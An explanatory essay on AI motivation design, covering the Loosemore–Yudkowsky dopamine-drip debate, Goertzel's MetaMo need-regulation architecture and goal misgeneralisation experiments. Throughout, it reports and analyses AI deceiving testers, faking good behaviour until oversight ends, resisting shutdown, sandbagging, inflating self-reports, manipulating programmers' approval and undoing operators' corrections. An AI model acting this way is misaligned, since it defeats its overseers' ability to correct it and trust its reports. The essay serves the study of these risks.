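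Training maximised expected reward, but it produced an agent that writes down a plan, follows it for a while and sometimes replaces it. When people wrote the plan instead, the same trained agent completed Crafter by collecting diamonds, which it never did on its own. Only the plan changed, so by the test for a controlling part, the written plan controlled at least some of what the agent pursued.

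## Loosemore and Yudkowsky on a machine told to make people happy

The Tileworld agents had an unambiguous goal, to stand on a hole. Most of what people want is harder to put into code. In a 2012 New Yorker article, the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure, and suggested it might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar example from a MIRI document, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars than to build a world they would enjoy.

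Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought these stories were incoherent. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argues that they describe the faults of one kind of design, a logical system with an expected-utility core, and that a machine with those faults could never become clever enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and others replied that the machine could understand its makers perfectly and still use the dopamine drip.

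### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore calls the first design "Canonical Logical AI". It has symbols that each stand for something in the world, such as "person" or "happy", and rules for combining them into statements that can be more or less true. Its goals are also such statements. The system breaks each goal into subgoals and chooses its actions by expected utility. Its core is logical even if it uses, for example, a neural network to recognise images.

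According to Loosemore, people who predict the drip also assume that this system never reconsiders a conclusion. It can be uncertain about things, but once it has concluded that the drip serves its goal, it won't check its reasoning for errors, even if its engineers protest. He calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

His alternative is "swarm relaxation", which works roughly like this:

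1. The system consists of a great many small units. A unit may stand for something in the world, but it may equally mean nothing by itself.
2. Weak constraints link the units. Each one is a mild pressure that other constraints can outweigh.
3. All the units keep adjusting at the same time, to satisfy as many constraints as they can, until the pattern settles.
4. The system interprets and chooses its goals by this same process, so anything it knows can affect what it tries to do.

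Suppose one unit represents an interpretation of the goal ("happiness is a high dopamine level") and another represents a plan ("put everyone on the drip"). Both start on, and each supports the other. A unit stays on only if the pressures on it add up to more than 0.

| Source of the pressure | On the reading | On the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The other unit, while it is on | +3 | +3 |
| Textbooks about dopamine | +1 | |
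| The way people talk about happiness | −3 | |
| People's protests | | −2 |
| The need to use force | | −2 |
| The fact that the change is permanent | | −2 |

The reading's total is +1, so it stays on for now. The plan's total is −3, so it switches off. Without the plan's support, the reading's total falls to −2, and the reading switches off too. The protests were only about the plan, but they helped change how the system interprets its goal.

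The plan would still have switched off if the designers had left out any one of these pressures. Loosemore likes the design for this reason, and contrasts it with systems in which one badly written goal can ruin everything. But the network's safety depends on the numbers. If the two units supported each other with a strength of 7, the plan's total would be +1 and the reading's +5, and the network would settle on the drip.

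### The infallibility argument

Loosemore's main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. It used that reasoning to conclude that the drip is what its goal requires.
3. Almost everyone objects to the drip, which is strong evidence that this conclusion is mistaken.
4. A system that goes ahead anyway is treating a conclusion as beyond question while knowing that it isn't.
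5. A system that tolerates such a large contradiction here would do so elsewhere, and would never have become superintelligent.
6. So no superintelligence will put everyone on the drip for this reason.

He gives five reasons for the first premise. Abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, new information can overturn old beliefs, and probability estimates contain errors. Engineers may change how the system reasons, which may affect its conclusions in unexpected ways. The system also has to cut its searches short, and its answer may depend on where it stopped. This last problem applies to every real machine, though not to AIXI.

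The fifth premise is more prominent in a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, where Loosemore asks why anyone would expect the machine to have ignored an inconvenient truth only once. He argues that it would more likely have done so throughout its development.

Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, accepts this part of the argument, although he had previously argued MIRI's side. He imagines programmers asking an AI to stack blocks, turn off the lights and write a sonnet. Each request relies on unstated context. An AI that ignored context badly enough to choose the drip would have failed at these tasks long before anyone gave it power over the world.

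### Knowing without caring

The reply to Loosemore is that the third premise is false. If the goal is code that measures dopamine, people's objections are not evidence that the machine has misread the goal, because the drip does raise dopamine.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion thread about Loosemore's essay, opens with the reply that the machine would listen to the protests and realise that its programmers now thought they had given it the wrong goal. But it would have no reason to act on this, because its goal doesn't refer to what its programmers want. People often shorten the point to "the genie knows, but doesn't care".

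Another participant suggests that the assumption is really "goal infallibility". A machine whose job is to make human brain chemistry match a sample could doubt its methods and accept advice on improving them. Arguments about human rights or true happiness wouldn't persuade it, because they have no bearing on whether the chemistry matches.

Yudkowsky had made the underlying point in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with a mindless device, an "Outcome Pump" that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. You try to use it to rescue your mother from a burning building by asking for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. You wanted her alive, healthy and not traumatised, but you specified only distance.

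The pump doesn't understand anything, so it can't have misunderstood you. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complains that people cite the essay as proof that he expected superintelligences to struggle to understand human values. He says the complexity of those values matters because it makes it harder to get an AI to *want* the right thing.

MIRI's research agenda notes that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this don't decide that contraception is abhorrent. The agenda concludes that making an AI smart enough to work out its intended goals isn't sufficient, and that its designers must also build it to pursue them.

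In the thread, Loosemore concedes more than his paper suggests. He says the "doctrine" was only a label for what the machine would do. He meant that the machine would see its plan was crazy, but its design would compel it to continue. He also agrees that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the behaviour he criticises. He isn't worried, because he thinks a system built on such a mechanism would behave too erratically to learn enough to outsmart humanity.

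This shows that a system can in principle understand an intention without being motivated by it, but not whether anyone could build a superintelligence like that, or how likely they would be to do so by accident.

The test for a controlling part can distinguish the two properties. The experimenter has the programmers explain to the system that they never wanted a drip, which changes only what it believes about their intention.

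| What guides the system | What it does after the explanation |
|---|---|
| A fixed measure of dopamine | Carries on with the drip |
| A score for the programmers' approval | Looks for whatever will get the most approval |
| A score for its best estimate of what the programmers meant | Drops the drip |
| Weak constraints, with the strengths in the first table | Drops the drip |

All four systems might understand the explanation equally well. The third has an expected-utility core, so such a core doesn't by itself prevent a system from acting on its makers' intentions. The third system's designers would still have to write code that picks out "what the programmers meant", which is hard for the same reason as writing code that finds parcels in any model of the world.

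### Whether to wall off the goal

Loosemore's better argument is about engineering. The machine has to know a great deal about happiness to predict people. If its goal depends on a separate definition of happiness that this knowledge can't change, someone must have built the machine to keep the two apart. He thinks that's an unnatural way to build a mind, and his own design doesn't allow for such a separation.

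The two sides partly mean different things by "goal". As one participant in the thread points out, some people imagine a detailed goal, such as "make people happy, and here's a petabyte of information on what that is". Others imagine a rough goal whose details the system fills in by investigating or by asking people. New knowledge about happiness can change what the system does if its goal is rough, but if its goal is detailed, that knowledge can only help it reach a fixed target.

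Loosemore also asks why his opponents accept that an agent will revise an instrumental goal when the evidence shows that it isn't working, but don't expect it to revise a final goal in the same way. He calls the distinction artificial and suggests dropping the special status of final goals and using a very large number of constraints from context to prevent drift.

But there is a reason for the different standards. An agent revises an instrumental goal because the goal no longer serves something else it wants. If the delivery robot learns that a bridge has closed, it gives up on crossing it because it still wants to deliver the parcel. To revise a final goal this way, an agent would need something else to judge that goal by. It could use Loosemore's constraints, but they would then be part of what the system wants, and the designers would have to get them right.

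A critic in the thread argues that if a system can change what it values, the process that makes the change is its real, fixed value. Someone else replies that this stretches the word "value" too far. When a paperclip-making machine crashes, nobody says it wanted to crash, even though it was following its code. That reply seems right, and it's the same objection people make to calling every system an as-if maximiser. But the critic's practical point still holds, because somebody has to design the process that revises the goals, and a bad process can turn a good goal into a bad one.

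Removing the wall also doesn't guarantee that the system will find the right meaning. A machine that understands the word "happy" very well might conclude that people on the drip are happy, and some people would agree. But the programmers wanted more than happiness, just as the person with the Outcome Pump wanted more than distance.

### Asking the programmers first

A natural safeguard is to have the machine check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine whose preferences included satisfying its programmers might best satisfy its preferences by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this absurd, because a machine that has to ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring them.

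Loosemore thinks that Yudkowsky tacitly added a rule that efficiency matters most, and that designers could rank efficiency lower. But a maximiser doesn't need such a rule. It would perform brain surgery if that were more likely than an honest explanation to win the programmers' approval, just as AIXI takes over its reward signal when that yields more reward than honest work.

The two men describe different designs, and each is right about his own. Yudkowsky's machine treats approval as part of its score, so it looks for ways to increase the score, while Loosemore's treats approval as a condition that every action must meet, including surgery. Holtman's penalty and his legal filter differ in the same way, and Loosemore's check shares the filter's weaknesses. The machine must recognise which actions need approval, and it might get approval for the drip by describing it misleadingly.

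### Zero machines and seven billion people

Loosemore also appeals to experience. In 2014, nobody had built a logical AI that came near general human ability, so he counted zero examples of that design. He counted about seven billion examples of the second design, because he believes that human minds work by relaxing weak constraints.

The zero was correct, and it's a fair warning against confident claims about how such machines must behave. The warning applies equally to Loosemore's own claims about what they would do. The longer essay admits that nobody had built a general AI on swarm relaxation either.

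The world's seven billion people are weaker evidence for Loosemore's view than they seem. Even if he's right about how brains work, people have much else in common, including bodies, childhoods and other people who can punish them. Sotala suggests that many people may behave well only because society rewards and punishes them, in which case an AI that no longer had to answer to anyone might behave differently. Some people are also murderers, which shows that a context-sensitive mind can understand that its victim objects and still carry on.

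Loosemore's most optimistic claim is that even a badly designed logical AI would repair itself. It would notice the contradiction between its fallibility and its rigid behaviour, predict that this would make it unstable, and recommend a swarm-based redesign. Its plans would then go ahead only if they passed the code that checks them against its designers' intentions.

An expected-utility core would score this repair like any other action. Suppose its utility function gives 100 to a world where everyone is on the drip and 60 to the world that a redesigned, considerate version of itself would bring about. It would then keep its present design. If the contradiction gave it a probability p of breaking down and achieving nothing, keeping the design would be worth 100 × (1 − p), so it would choose the redesign once p was above 0.4. But if it could also fix the instability without changing its goal,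 it would do that instead, because that would be worth 100.

So the machine has good reason to correct mistakes in its arithmetic or its beliefs about the world, but usually no reason to correct its goal. Loosemore's argument requires the rigid goal to cause the breakdown, but if the goal is only a measure of dopamine, there is no contradiction to produce that breakdown.

He also expects developers to have the AI help redesign itself before it has access to any dopamine. That would help if the AI reported its faults honestly. Sotala points out that an AI with the wrong values might realise that its programmers would change them, and so behave well until testing was over. It would then pass the tests with the blocks and the sonnet, because it would understand what the programmers wanted to see.

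This possibility still does not explain why the AI would have the wrong values. Sotala suggests that the same good behaviour in training may fit several sets of values, which lead to different behaviour only when the AI is more capable. He once spoke to someone with strong psychopathic traits who had long believed that crying was a social tactic, yet had been charming and successful.

### How language models compare

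Loosemore deserves some credit for predicting that rigid logical designs would never lead to general intelligence and that systems closer to his own would. Today's most capable general systems are neural networks. Language models spread their knowledge across huge numbers of units, most of which have no clear meaning alone. They use context to work out what someone is asking for, so they don't need a hand-written definition of "happy".

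In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes should have changed MIRI's views. He accepts that MIRI never thought an AI would fail to understand human values. But he says its researchers also expected it to be hard to write down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that GPT-4 could already do much of this when asked.

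One of Barnett's examples is a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI described the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse has told it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail dramatically at that sort of task. He also stresses that GPT-4 both understood what people intended and generally did it, instead of following their instructions literally. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early.

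This is good evidence against the idea that an AI will take instructions literally by default, but weaker evidence that it will still act on people's intentions when it has a strong reason not to. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value.

Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, thinks the early understanding also helps with motivation. Natural selection couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. Language models learn early on from human writing what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, so later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith thinks this makes the concepts more likely to shape what the models want, but agrees that a model could understand them without being motivated by them.

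Current models also depart from Loosemore's prediction that swarm systems would be inherently stable. Carlsmith notes that models sometimes deceive people, resist shutdown or deliberately underperform. They mostly seem to do this for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful, and Carlsmith had yet to see a worrying case of a model going rogue for some truly alien goal. These observations are much more reassuring about strange goals than about obedience.

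Language models aren't quite swarm relaxation systems either, because a typical one passes its input through a fixed series of layers to produce each piece of text, rather than adjusting repeatedly until all the parts are consistent. Nothing in this process ensures that the designers' intentions prevail. Developers also commonly train models with numerical rewards, so a single score can shape a system even if the system never calculates one when it acts.

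An older example of Yudkowsky's shows what could go wrong if a maximiser contained a learned judge of outcomes. He imagined a neural network that had learned to recognise smiling faces, and a superintelligence whose goal was to produce whatever the network recognised. The superintelligence might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person. The AI could tell them apart, but its goal would depend on the network's judgement, not its own.

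Image classifiers do make mistakes of this kind. Carlsmith points out that they can be fooled by pictures that wouldn't fool a human, but are still reliable enough for many practical uses. An ordinary user rarely comes across such a picture, whereas a maximiser would search for one. The same applies to Barnett's proposal to ask a language model which outcomes are good. Its answers might be good enough to guide a system that follows instructions and refuses dangerous actions, the kind Carlsmith recommends building, but not good enough for a core that looks for the highest-scoring outcome it can find.

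## OpenPsi and MetaMo: regulating needs instead of maximising a score

A maximiser searches for extreme outcomes because a higher score is always better. One way to remove that incentive is to give a system needs it can satisfy, as a meal satisfies hunger. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has worked towards such a design for over a decade. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) describes the latest version, an agent that talks to people and tries to keep a set of needs within acceptable limits.

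### From OpenCog to MetaMo

Goertzel's earlier system, OpenCog, was closer to a maximiser. In a 2015 article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he says its programmers would give it several weighted top-level goals, and it would look for actions with a high probability of achieving them. He phrases three of the goals as maximising something, such as pleasure across the universe, and the list also includes self-preservation.

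Goertzel didn't expect these goals to control the system tightly. An exact formula for a goal such as novelty may take too much computation, so the system would work towards its own approximation. A bad approximation could lead it to register novelty where there was none, and to conclude that a better approximation wouldn't reveal any more. He was also willing to let the system change its top-level goals. He thought an advanced mind stuck with goals from a much more primitive one might end up with a contorted psychology, as people have with their inherited drives for sex and status.

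OpenPsi, the part that handles motivation, builds on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory and on Joscha Bach's cognitive architecture, MicroPsi. In the *Joscha Bach* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bach describes an agent as a controller that generates its own set points. The simplest controller is a thermostat, which measures how far the temperature is from its set point and acts to reduce the difference.

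According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), MicroPsi has the most detailed account of where goals come from of any such architecture. Mikeda and Goertzel think the BDI model lacks such an account, since it covers how agents choose among desires but not how those desires arise or change in strength.

MetaMo adds a formal layer above OpenPsi, with two opposing "overgoals". *Individuation* favours self-preservation, a stable identity and respect for safety limits, while *transcendence* favours exploration and growth. MetaMo therefore includes, by design, the self-preservation drive that Omohundro warned about. It places this drive under the same overgoal as respect for safety limits, although the two could conflict if people wanted to replace the agent.

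### One turn of a conversation

Mikeda and Goertzel's main example is CompanionAgent, which guides people through meditation. A student opens a session in distress, and the agent goes through ten stages:

1. *Perception*: it encodes the message, the context and relevant memories, and detects signs of distress.
2. *Need estimation*: it measures how far each need is from its target. The gaps for nurturing, affinity (closeness to the student) and competence have grown.
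3. *Cognitive modulation*: these gaps set its style of thinking, which becomes more alert, more detailed and more attentive to the student.
4. *Feeling*: it summarises its state with a label, "concern".
5. *Appraisal*: it classifies the situation as a distressed person opening up.
6. *Candidate generation*: it lists possible actions, including empathising, guiding the student's breathing and staying silent.
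7. *Scoring and selection*: a quick method favours empathising, and a slower one favours empathising and then guiding the breathing. The agent blends the two and picks the second action.
8. *Execution*: it carries out the action, and only now produces the words.
9. *Evaluation and learning*: it compares the effect on its needs with what it expected. The student responds well, so it becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations.
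10. *Governor*: it limits how far its motivational state can move before the next turn.

Stage 3 comes before stage 5 so that the agent can interpret the same remark differently depending on its state. A second example, ResearchAgent, uses the same stages with different weights. Someone asks it to summarise the literature on sleep and memory. Because the request is very broad, the agent's need to reduce uncertainty rises, and it asks a clarifying question before starting a resource-intensive search.

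The role of stage 4 is less clear. Mikeda and Goertzel say that feelings prepare the agent's decision, but none of their formulas for the later stages uses the feeling. An agent that implemented the formulas as written would make the same choices without stage 4. The feeling label would still help a person see what state the agent was in.

### How a gap becomes an urge

The agent's needs include competence, affiliation, legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits) and the others in the example. Each has a target band, much as a healthy body keeps its temperature within a range. An *urge* is the pressure to act on a need:

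uᵢ = ωᵢ × φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the target for need i, nᵢ is its current level, ωᵢ is its importance, and φᵢ is a function that turns the gap between target and level into urgency. Mikeda and Goertzel call nᵢ a deficit, but the subtraction makes sense only if nᵢ is a level. They want φᵢ to be nonlinear, so that large gaps count disproportionately more than small ones.

Suppose φᵢ squares the gap. Competence has a weight of 1 and a gap of 0.2, so its urge is 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. Affiliation has a weight of 0.5 and a gap of 0.8, so its urge is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. The agent therefore attends to affiliation first. Once the affiliation gap shrinks to 0.2, that urge falls to 0.02 and the agent turns to competence, even though the targets and weights haven't changed.

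The urge disappears when the gap reaches zero. An agent on good enough terms with a user has no further reason to seek closeness, whereas a maximiser whose utility rose with affiliation would always seek more. Mikeda and Goertzel want to avoid an agent that tries to maximise nurturing forever, "like some pathological caretaker".

This depends on the choice of φᵢ. They suggest a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The most common sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), equals 0.5 when x is 0, so an agent using it would feel an urge even with every need on target unless the designers shifted the curve. With squaring, overshooting a target by 0.2 creates the same urge as falling short by 0.2, so the agent would need another signal to determine which way to move.

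### How the agent thinks

The needs also determine six *modulators*, which set how the agent thinks:

| Modulator | What it sets |
|---|---|
| Valence | How positive or negative the agent's outlook is |
| Arousal | How fast it thinks and how ready it is to act |
| Dominance | Whether it tends to approach or avoid things |
| Resolution level | How much detail it considers, at the expense of speed |
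| Focus | How firmly it keeps to its active goals, and how sure it must be before it asserts something |
| Exteroception | How much it attends to the user and how much to its own thoughts |

Mikeda and Goertzel say that needs determine what the agent pursues and modulators determine how it does so. One modulator, arousal, comes from the sum of all the urges, so an agent with several unmet needs thinks faster, but its targets don't change.

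The distinction is less clear for focus. An agent with high focus keeps working on its active goal when an agent with low focus would switch, so focus works much like a BDI agent's rule for reconsidering. In Tileworld, changing only that rule changed which holes an agent pursued. A modulator could therefore be the part that controls what the agent is doing now, even though it never alters a need.

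### Fast and slow choice

The fast path acts on the most pressing need with little deliberation. The slow path scores each candidate action a against all the agent's goals:

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Πⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) × Πₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)

For each goal i, wᵢ is its weight, the C terms are considerations in favour of the action, pᵢ is the number of those considerations, and the D terms are objections. C and D are assumed to run from 0 to 1. The formula takes the geometric mean of the C terms, so one low score pulls the result down more than it would an ordinary average. If an action scores 0.9 on one consideration and 0.1 on another, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is √0.09 = 0.3. An objection of 0.9 then cuts the goal's contribution to a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

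Mikeda and Goertzel say this makes strong objections act like vetoes, especially objections about legitimacy or safety. But in the formula, an objection affects only the goal it belongs to. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy each have a weight of 1. A comforting lie scores 0.9 for nurturing and, because of a maximum objection, 0 for legitimacy. An honest reply scores 0.4 for each goal. The lie therefore has the higher total, 0.9 against 0.8. For a real veto, the designers would have to enter the objection under every goal, or remove the lie before scoring, as Holtman's legal filter would.

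The agent then blends the two paths:

π(a) = λ × π_fast(a) + (1 − λ) × π_slow(a)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. It rises with urgency and arousal, and falls when the situation calls for careful thought. Suppose that in the meditation example the fast path gives empathising a preference of 0.6 and the combined action 0.4, while the slow path gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With λ at 0.5, empathising gets 0.4 and the combined action 0.6, so the agent chooses the combined action. If λ rose above 0.75, the agent would only empathise.

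The objections are in the slow path, so they too lose influence in an emergency. The design partly compensates by lowering λ when the agent detects a risk to legitimacy, but this works only if the agent detects the risk in time.

### Limits on change

After each turn, the governor moves the agent's motivational state part of the way from its old value x to a proposed value x*:

new state = (1 − α) × x + α × x*

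Individuation lowers α, and transcendence raises it. If arousal is 0.2 and the proposed value is 0.7, arousal moves to 0.3 when α is 0.2 and to 0.5 when α is 0.6.

MetaMo's stability condition asks for more than small steps. Let F be one complete update, and let x and y be two motivational states the agent might be in when the same thing happens to it. The condition is:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c less than 1

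Here d is the distance between two states and ε is the slack. If c is 0.5 and there is no slack, a difference of 8 shrinks to at most 4 after one cycle, 2 after two and 1 after three. An agent that starts a session agitated therefore soon behaves much like one that started calm. With a slack of 1, the upper bounds are 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and they approach 2 from above.

The governor alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the proposed update doubles any difference between two states. With α fixed at 0.2, the blended update still multiplies the difference by 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. After three cycles, a difference of 8 grows to about 14. This is much less than the 64 it would reach without the governor, but the agent is still becoming less stable. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they haven't completed the mathematical link between their scoring rule and the stability condition.

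A stable agent can still settle into a bad state, because the condition makes states converge but doesn't ensure that they converge on a good one. This convergence could even undo a correction. If an operator adjusts the agent's current goals by 8 units but leaves the update rule unchanged, at most 1 unit of the adjustment remains after three cycles. A lasting correction would have to change the rule itself, for example by altering a target.

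Goertzel's related work on goals that recover from disturbance has the same difficulty. In *Goals That Grow Back*, he describes trying to improve how a group of agents keep and update their goals. A reader of the post objected that the repair mechanism can detect a departure from the old goal but can't distinguish damage from a justified correction. The agent might therefore restore the goal that somebody was trying to change.

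### Whether regulation is a kind of maximising

The negative sum of the agent's urges is a utility function. With the competence and affiliation gaps above, its value starts at −0.36 and can rise no higher than 0. An agent that maximised this function would also lose interest in affiliation once affiliation reached its target. Mikeda and Goertzel themselves write that CompanionAgent chooses silence when it "maximizes overall need regulation", and their slow path searches for high scores, as any other maximiser does.

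So an expected-utility core could have bounded goals too, if its designers gave it a suitable utility function. The two designs still differ in how they treat risk. Suppose a goal has two considerations, and a gamble is equally likely to score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, or the reverse. An expected-utility core that used the geometric mean as its utility function would score the gamble 0, because both outcomes have a geometric mean of 0. The slow path's formula doesn't include probabilities. If its designers entered the average score for each consideration, the gamble would score √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, the same as a guaranteed half-success on both.

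A bigger difference appears once every need is on target. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user will drift away tomorrow, which would reopen the affiliation gap of 0.8. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.32 = 0.0032. A maximiser that looked ahead would send a message to keep the user coming back if the loss from sending it were smaller than that. It might never stop acting, because there is nearly always another small risk to reduce. An agent that responded only to its present gaps would not send the message, because every need is already on target.

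CompanionAgent falls somewhere in between, because its urges depend on present gaps but its slow path can also consider long-term goals and reason about consequences. The better it gets at planning ahead, the more often it will find reasons to act even when there is no present gap. Limiting how much the agent can gain by bounding its wants doesn't by itself limit what it will do to secure that gain.

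They also don't protect against tampering. The agent can close the affiliation gap by improving its relationship with the user or by changing its estimate of that relationship. Either reduces the urge to zero, just as AIXI gets its reward whether it does the task or fakes the signal.

The human mind may be closer to the regulating design. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it has many partly independent mechanisms that evaluate different aspects of a situation at once, rather than computing a single utility for it. Something still has to settle conflicts between these mechanisms. In Goertzel's *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, an imaginary AI that guides the world economy must either upgrade itself, with a 2% risk of becoming unstable, or wait and run a similar risk of destruction by terrorists. Goertzel would rather describe this as a conflict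 between values than reduce it to one target. But the AI still has to choose, and in Mikeda and Goertzel's design the weights would determine its choice.

The strongest remaining argument for the design is that people can inspect it. The agent stores its needs, urges and modulators as explicit variables, and it selects an action such as "empathise, then guide the breathing" before it writes any text. An engineer who wants to know why the agent said something can look up which need was pressing and how each action scored. An expected-utility core can keep similar records, but today's language models have no explicit list of needs. Mikeda and Goertzel warn that a system might still learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective, which would make the records misleading.

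### Goertzel and Muehlhauser on stupid goals

Goertzel also doubts that a mind divides neatly into an intelligence and a set of goals. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a conversation with MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser, he provisionally defines intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. By this definition, a machine that rearranged every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse could be extremely intelligent. But Goertzel thinks this goal is stupid and that a very intelligent system would be unlikely to keep it.

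Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by Goertzel's standards. He thought the machine would probably keep it, for the reasons Omohundro had given.

Goertzel's better argument was that working everything out from explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real mind must rely partly on processes that don't refer to its goals. As those processes interact with the world, they may gradually lead the mind away from some goals and towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument that the mind would lose the Mickey Mouse goal, and added that Muehlhauser had none that such a machine was possible in practice.

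*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel allowed that this might be true in principle, but proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and final goals are closely connected in practice. He thought a superintelligence built only to calculate the digits of pi would very likely end up with a less idiotic goal. He also thought describing a superhuman mind as an optimiser might be like a dog describing a person as an "eating and mating power".

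In the comments on the dialogue, one reader pointed out that some people happily devote their lives to pi, which offers endless work in mathematics and computing. Another said that nobody knows which goals are compatible with great optimising power, so anyone who claims that intelligence favours good goals has to show it. A third suggested that silly goals would be rare simply because they wouldn't attract funding and the makers or the government would shut the machine down. That seems plausible if the machine's goal is obvious, but less so if the machine hides it.

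In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible both in theory, as with AIXI, and physically. This answers Goertzel's suspicion that such a machine may be impossible, but not his claim that it is unlikely.

Even if Goertzel is right about drift, it gives little reason for optimism, because the same processes could also carry a mind away from good goals. He hoped that a properly raised OpenCog system would be benevolent, but admitted that his intuition was stronger than his arguments. He has since looked for ways to control drift. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) explores how a system could rewrite itself while keeping its goals or changing them at a moderate pace. MetaMo's governor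 has a similar purpose.

### What exists so far

Most of the 2026 design is a proposal. Mikeda and Goertzel describe their paper as a synthesis with some of the mathematics worked out, not a complete implemented system. CompanionAgent and ResearchAgent are illustrations, and the student's relief is part of the example. The paper also leaves open how the agent should represent legitimacy, and much of the agent's safety would depend on that.

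Zewdu's *OpenCog Hyperon* reports a working version of OpenPsi's model of needs, written in the programming language of Hyperon, OpenCog's successor. The forum notice *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* links to public code for MetaMo. Working code shows that such components can be built, but it isn't evidence that an agent with them behaves better.

Goertzel's team also runs agents on OmegaClaw, the system that Mikeda and Goertzel suggest as a base for their design. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes the first of these agents, Max Botnick, as language models with a thin layer of symbolic memory and reasoning. When a colleague asked Max to check its beliefs about itself, it recorded seven as honestly as it could. Goertzel reports that five were inflated, which became clear only when another colleague challenged them. Anyone could have read the beliefs in Max's memory,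 but most would have misled them. Explicit records of needs could be wrong in the same way.

Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (August 2026) lists motivation with several objectives among the components his team hopes to combine. The team plans to add one component at a time and compare the agent with and without it, but doesn't yet have the tests. One technique he proposes is to replace a single part and see what changes, such as giving an agent that gets lost a perfect map to find out whether the problem was its map or its planning.

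The same technique would show whether the needs control the agent's behaviour. An experimenter could keep the language model and the memory fixed, lower the target for affiliation, and see whether the agent sought company less. If it talked to people exactly as before, the language model would be determining what the agent pursues, regardless of the recorded needs.

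## Maze-solving networks and whether trained agents have a fixed goal

In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, an engineer can look up the agent's needs because the designers wrote them down. Most of today's agents have no such list. Developers train a neural network to earn more reward, and the mechanism that handles its goals forms during training. The reward reflects what the developers wanted, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with the reward. Researchers have looked for these learned goals by moving the reward elsewhere and by editing the network's internal signals.

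### When the cheese moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play simple video games. In one, the network controlled a mouse that earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training, but the walls changed, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising a route. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

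They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The mouse could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes. If it had got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability instead. The same thing happened in other games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin is somewhere else | Ran to the end and usually missed the coin |
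| Maze with a line | A yellow line gives the reward | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests gives the reward, and there are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key |

The reward was correct in all these games, but it didn't distinguish between the intended goal and a substitute. A coin is worth 10 points in CoinRun. If the coin is always at the end, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that just runs right both average 10. If the coin is elsewhere in 2% of levels and the second agent always misses it there, that agent averages 9.8. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, this small difference was enough to produce much better results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that spreading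 the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The maze agent was harder to correct. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze to study how to reduce the problem, and credits AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with the idea for such a task.

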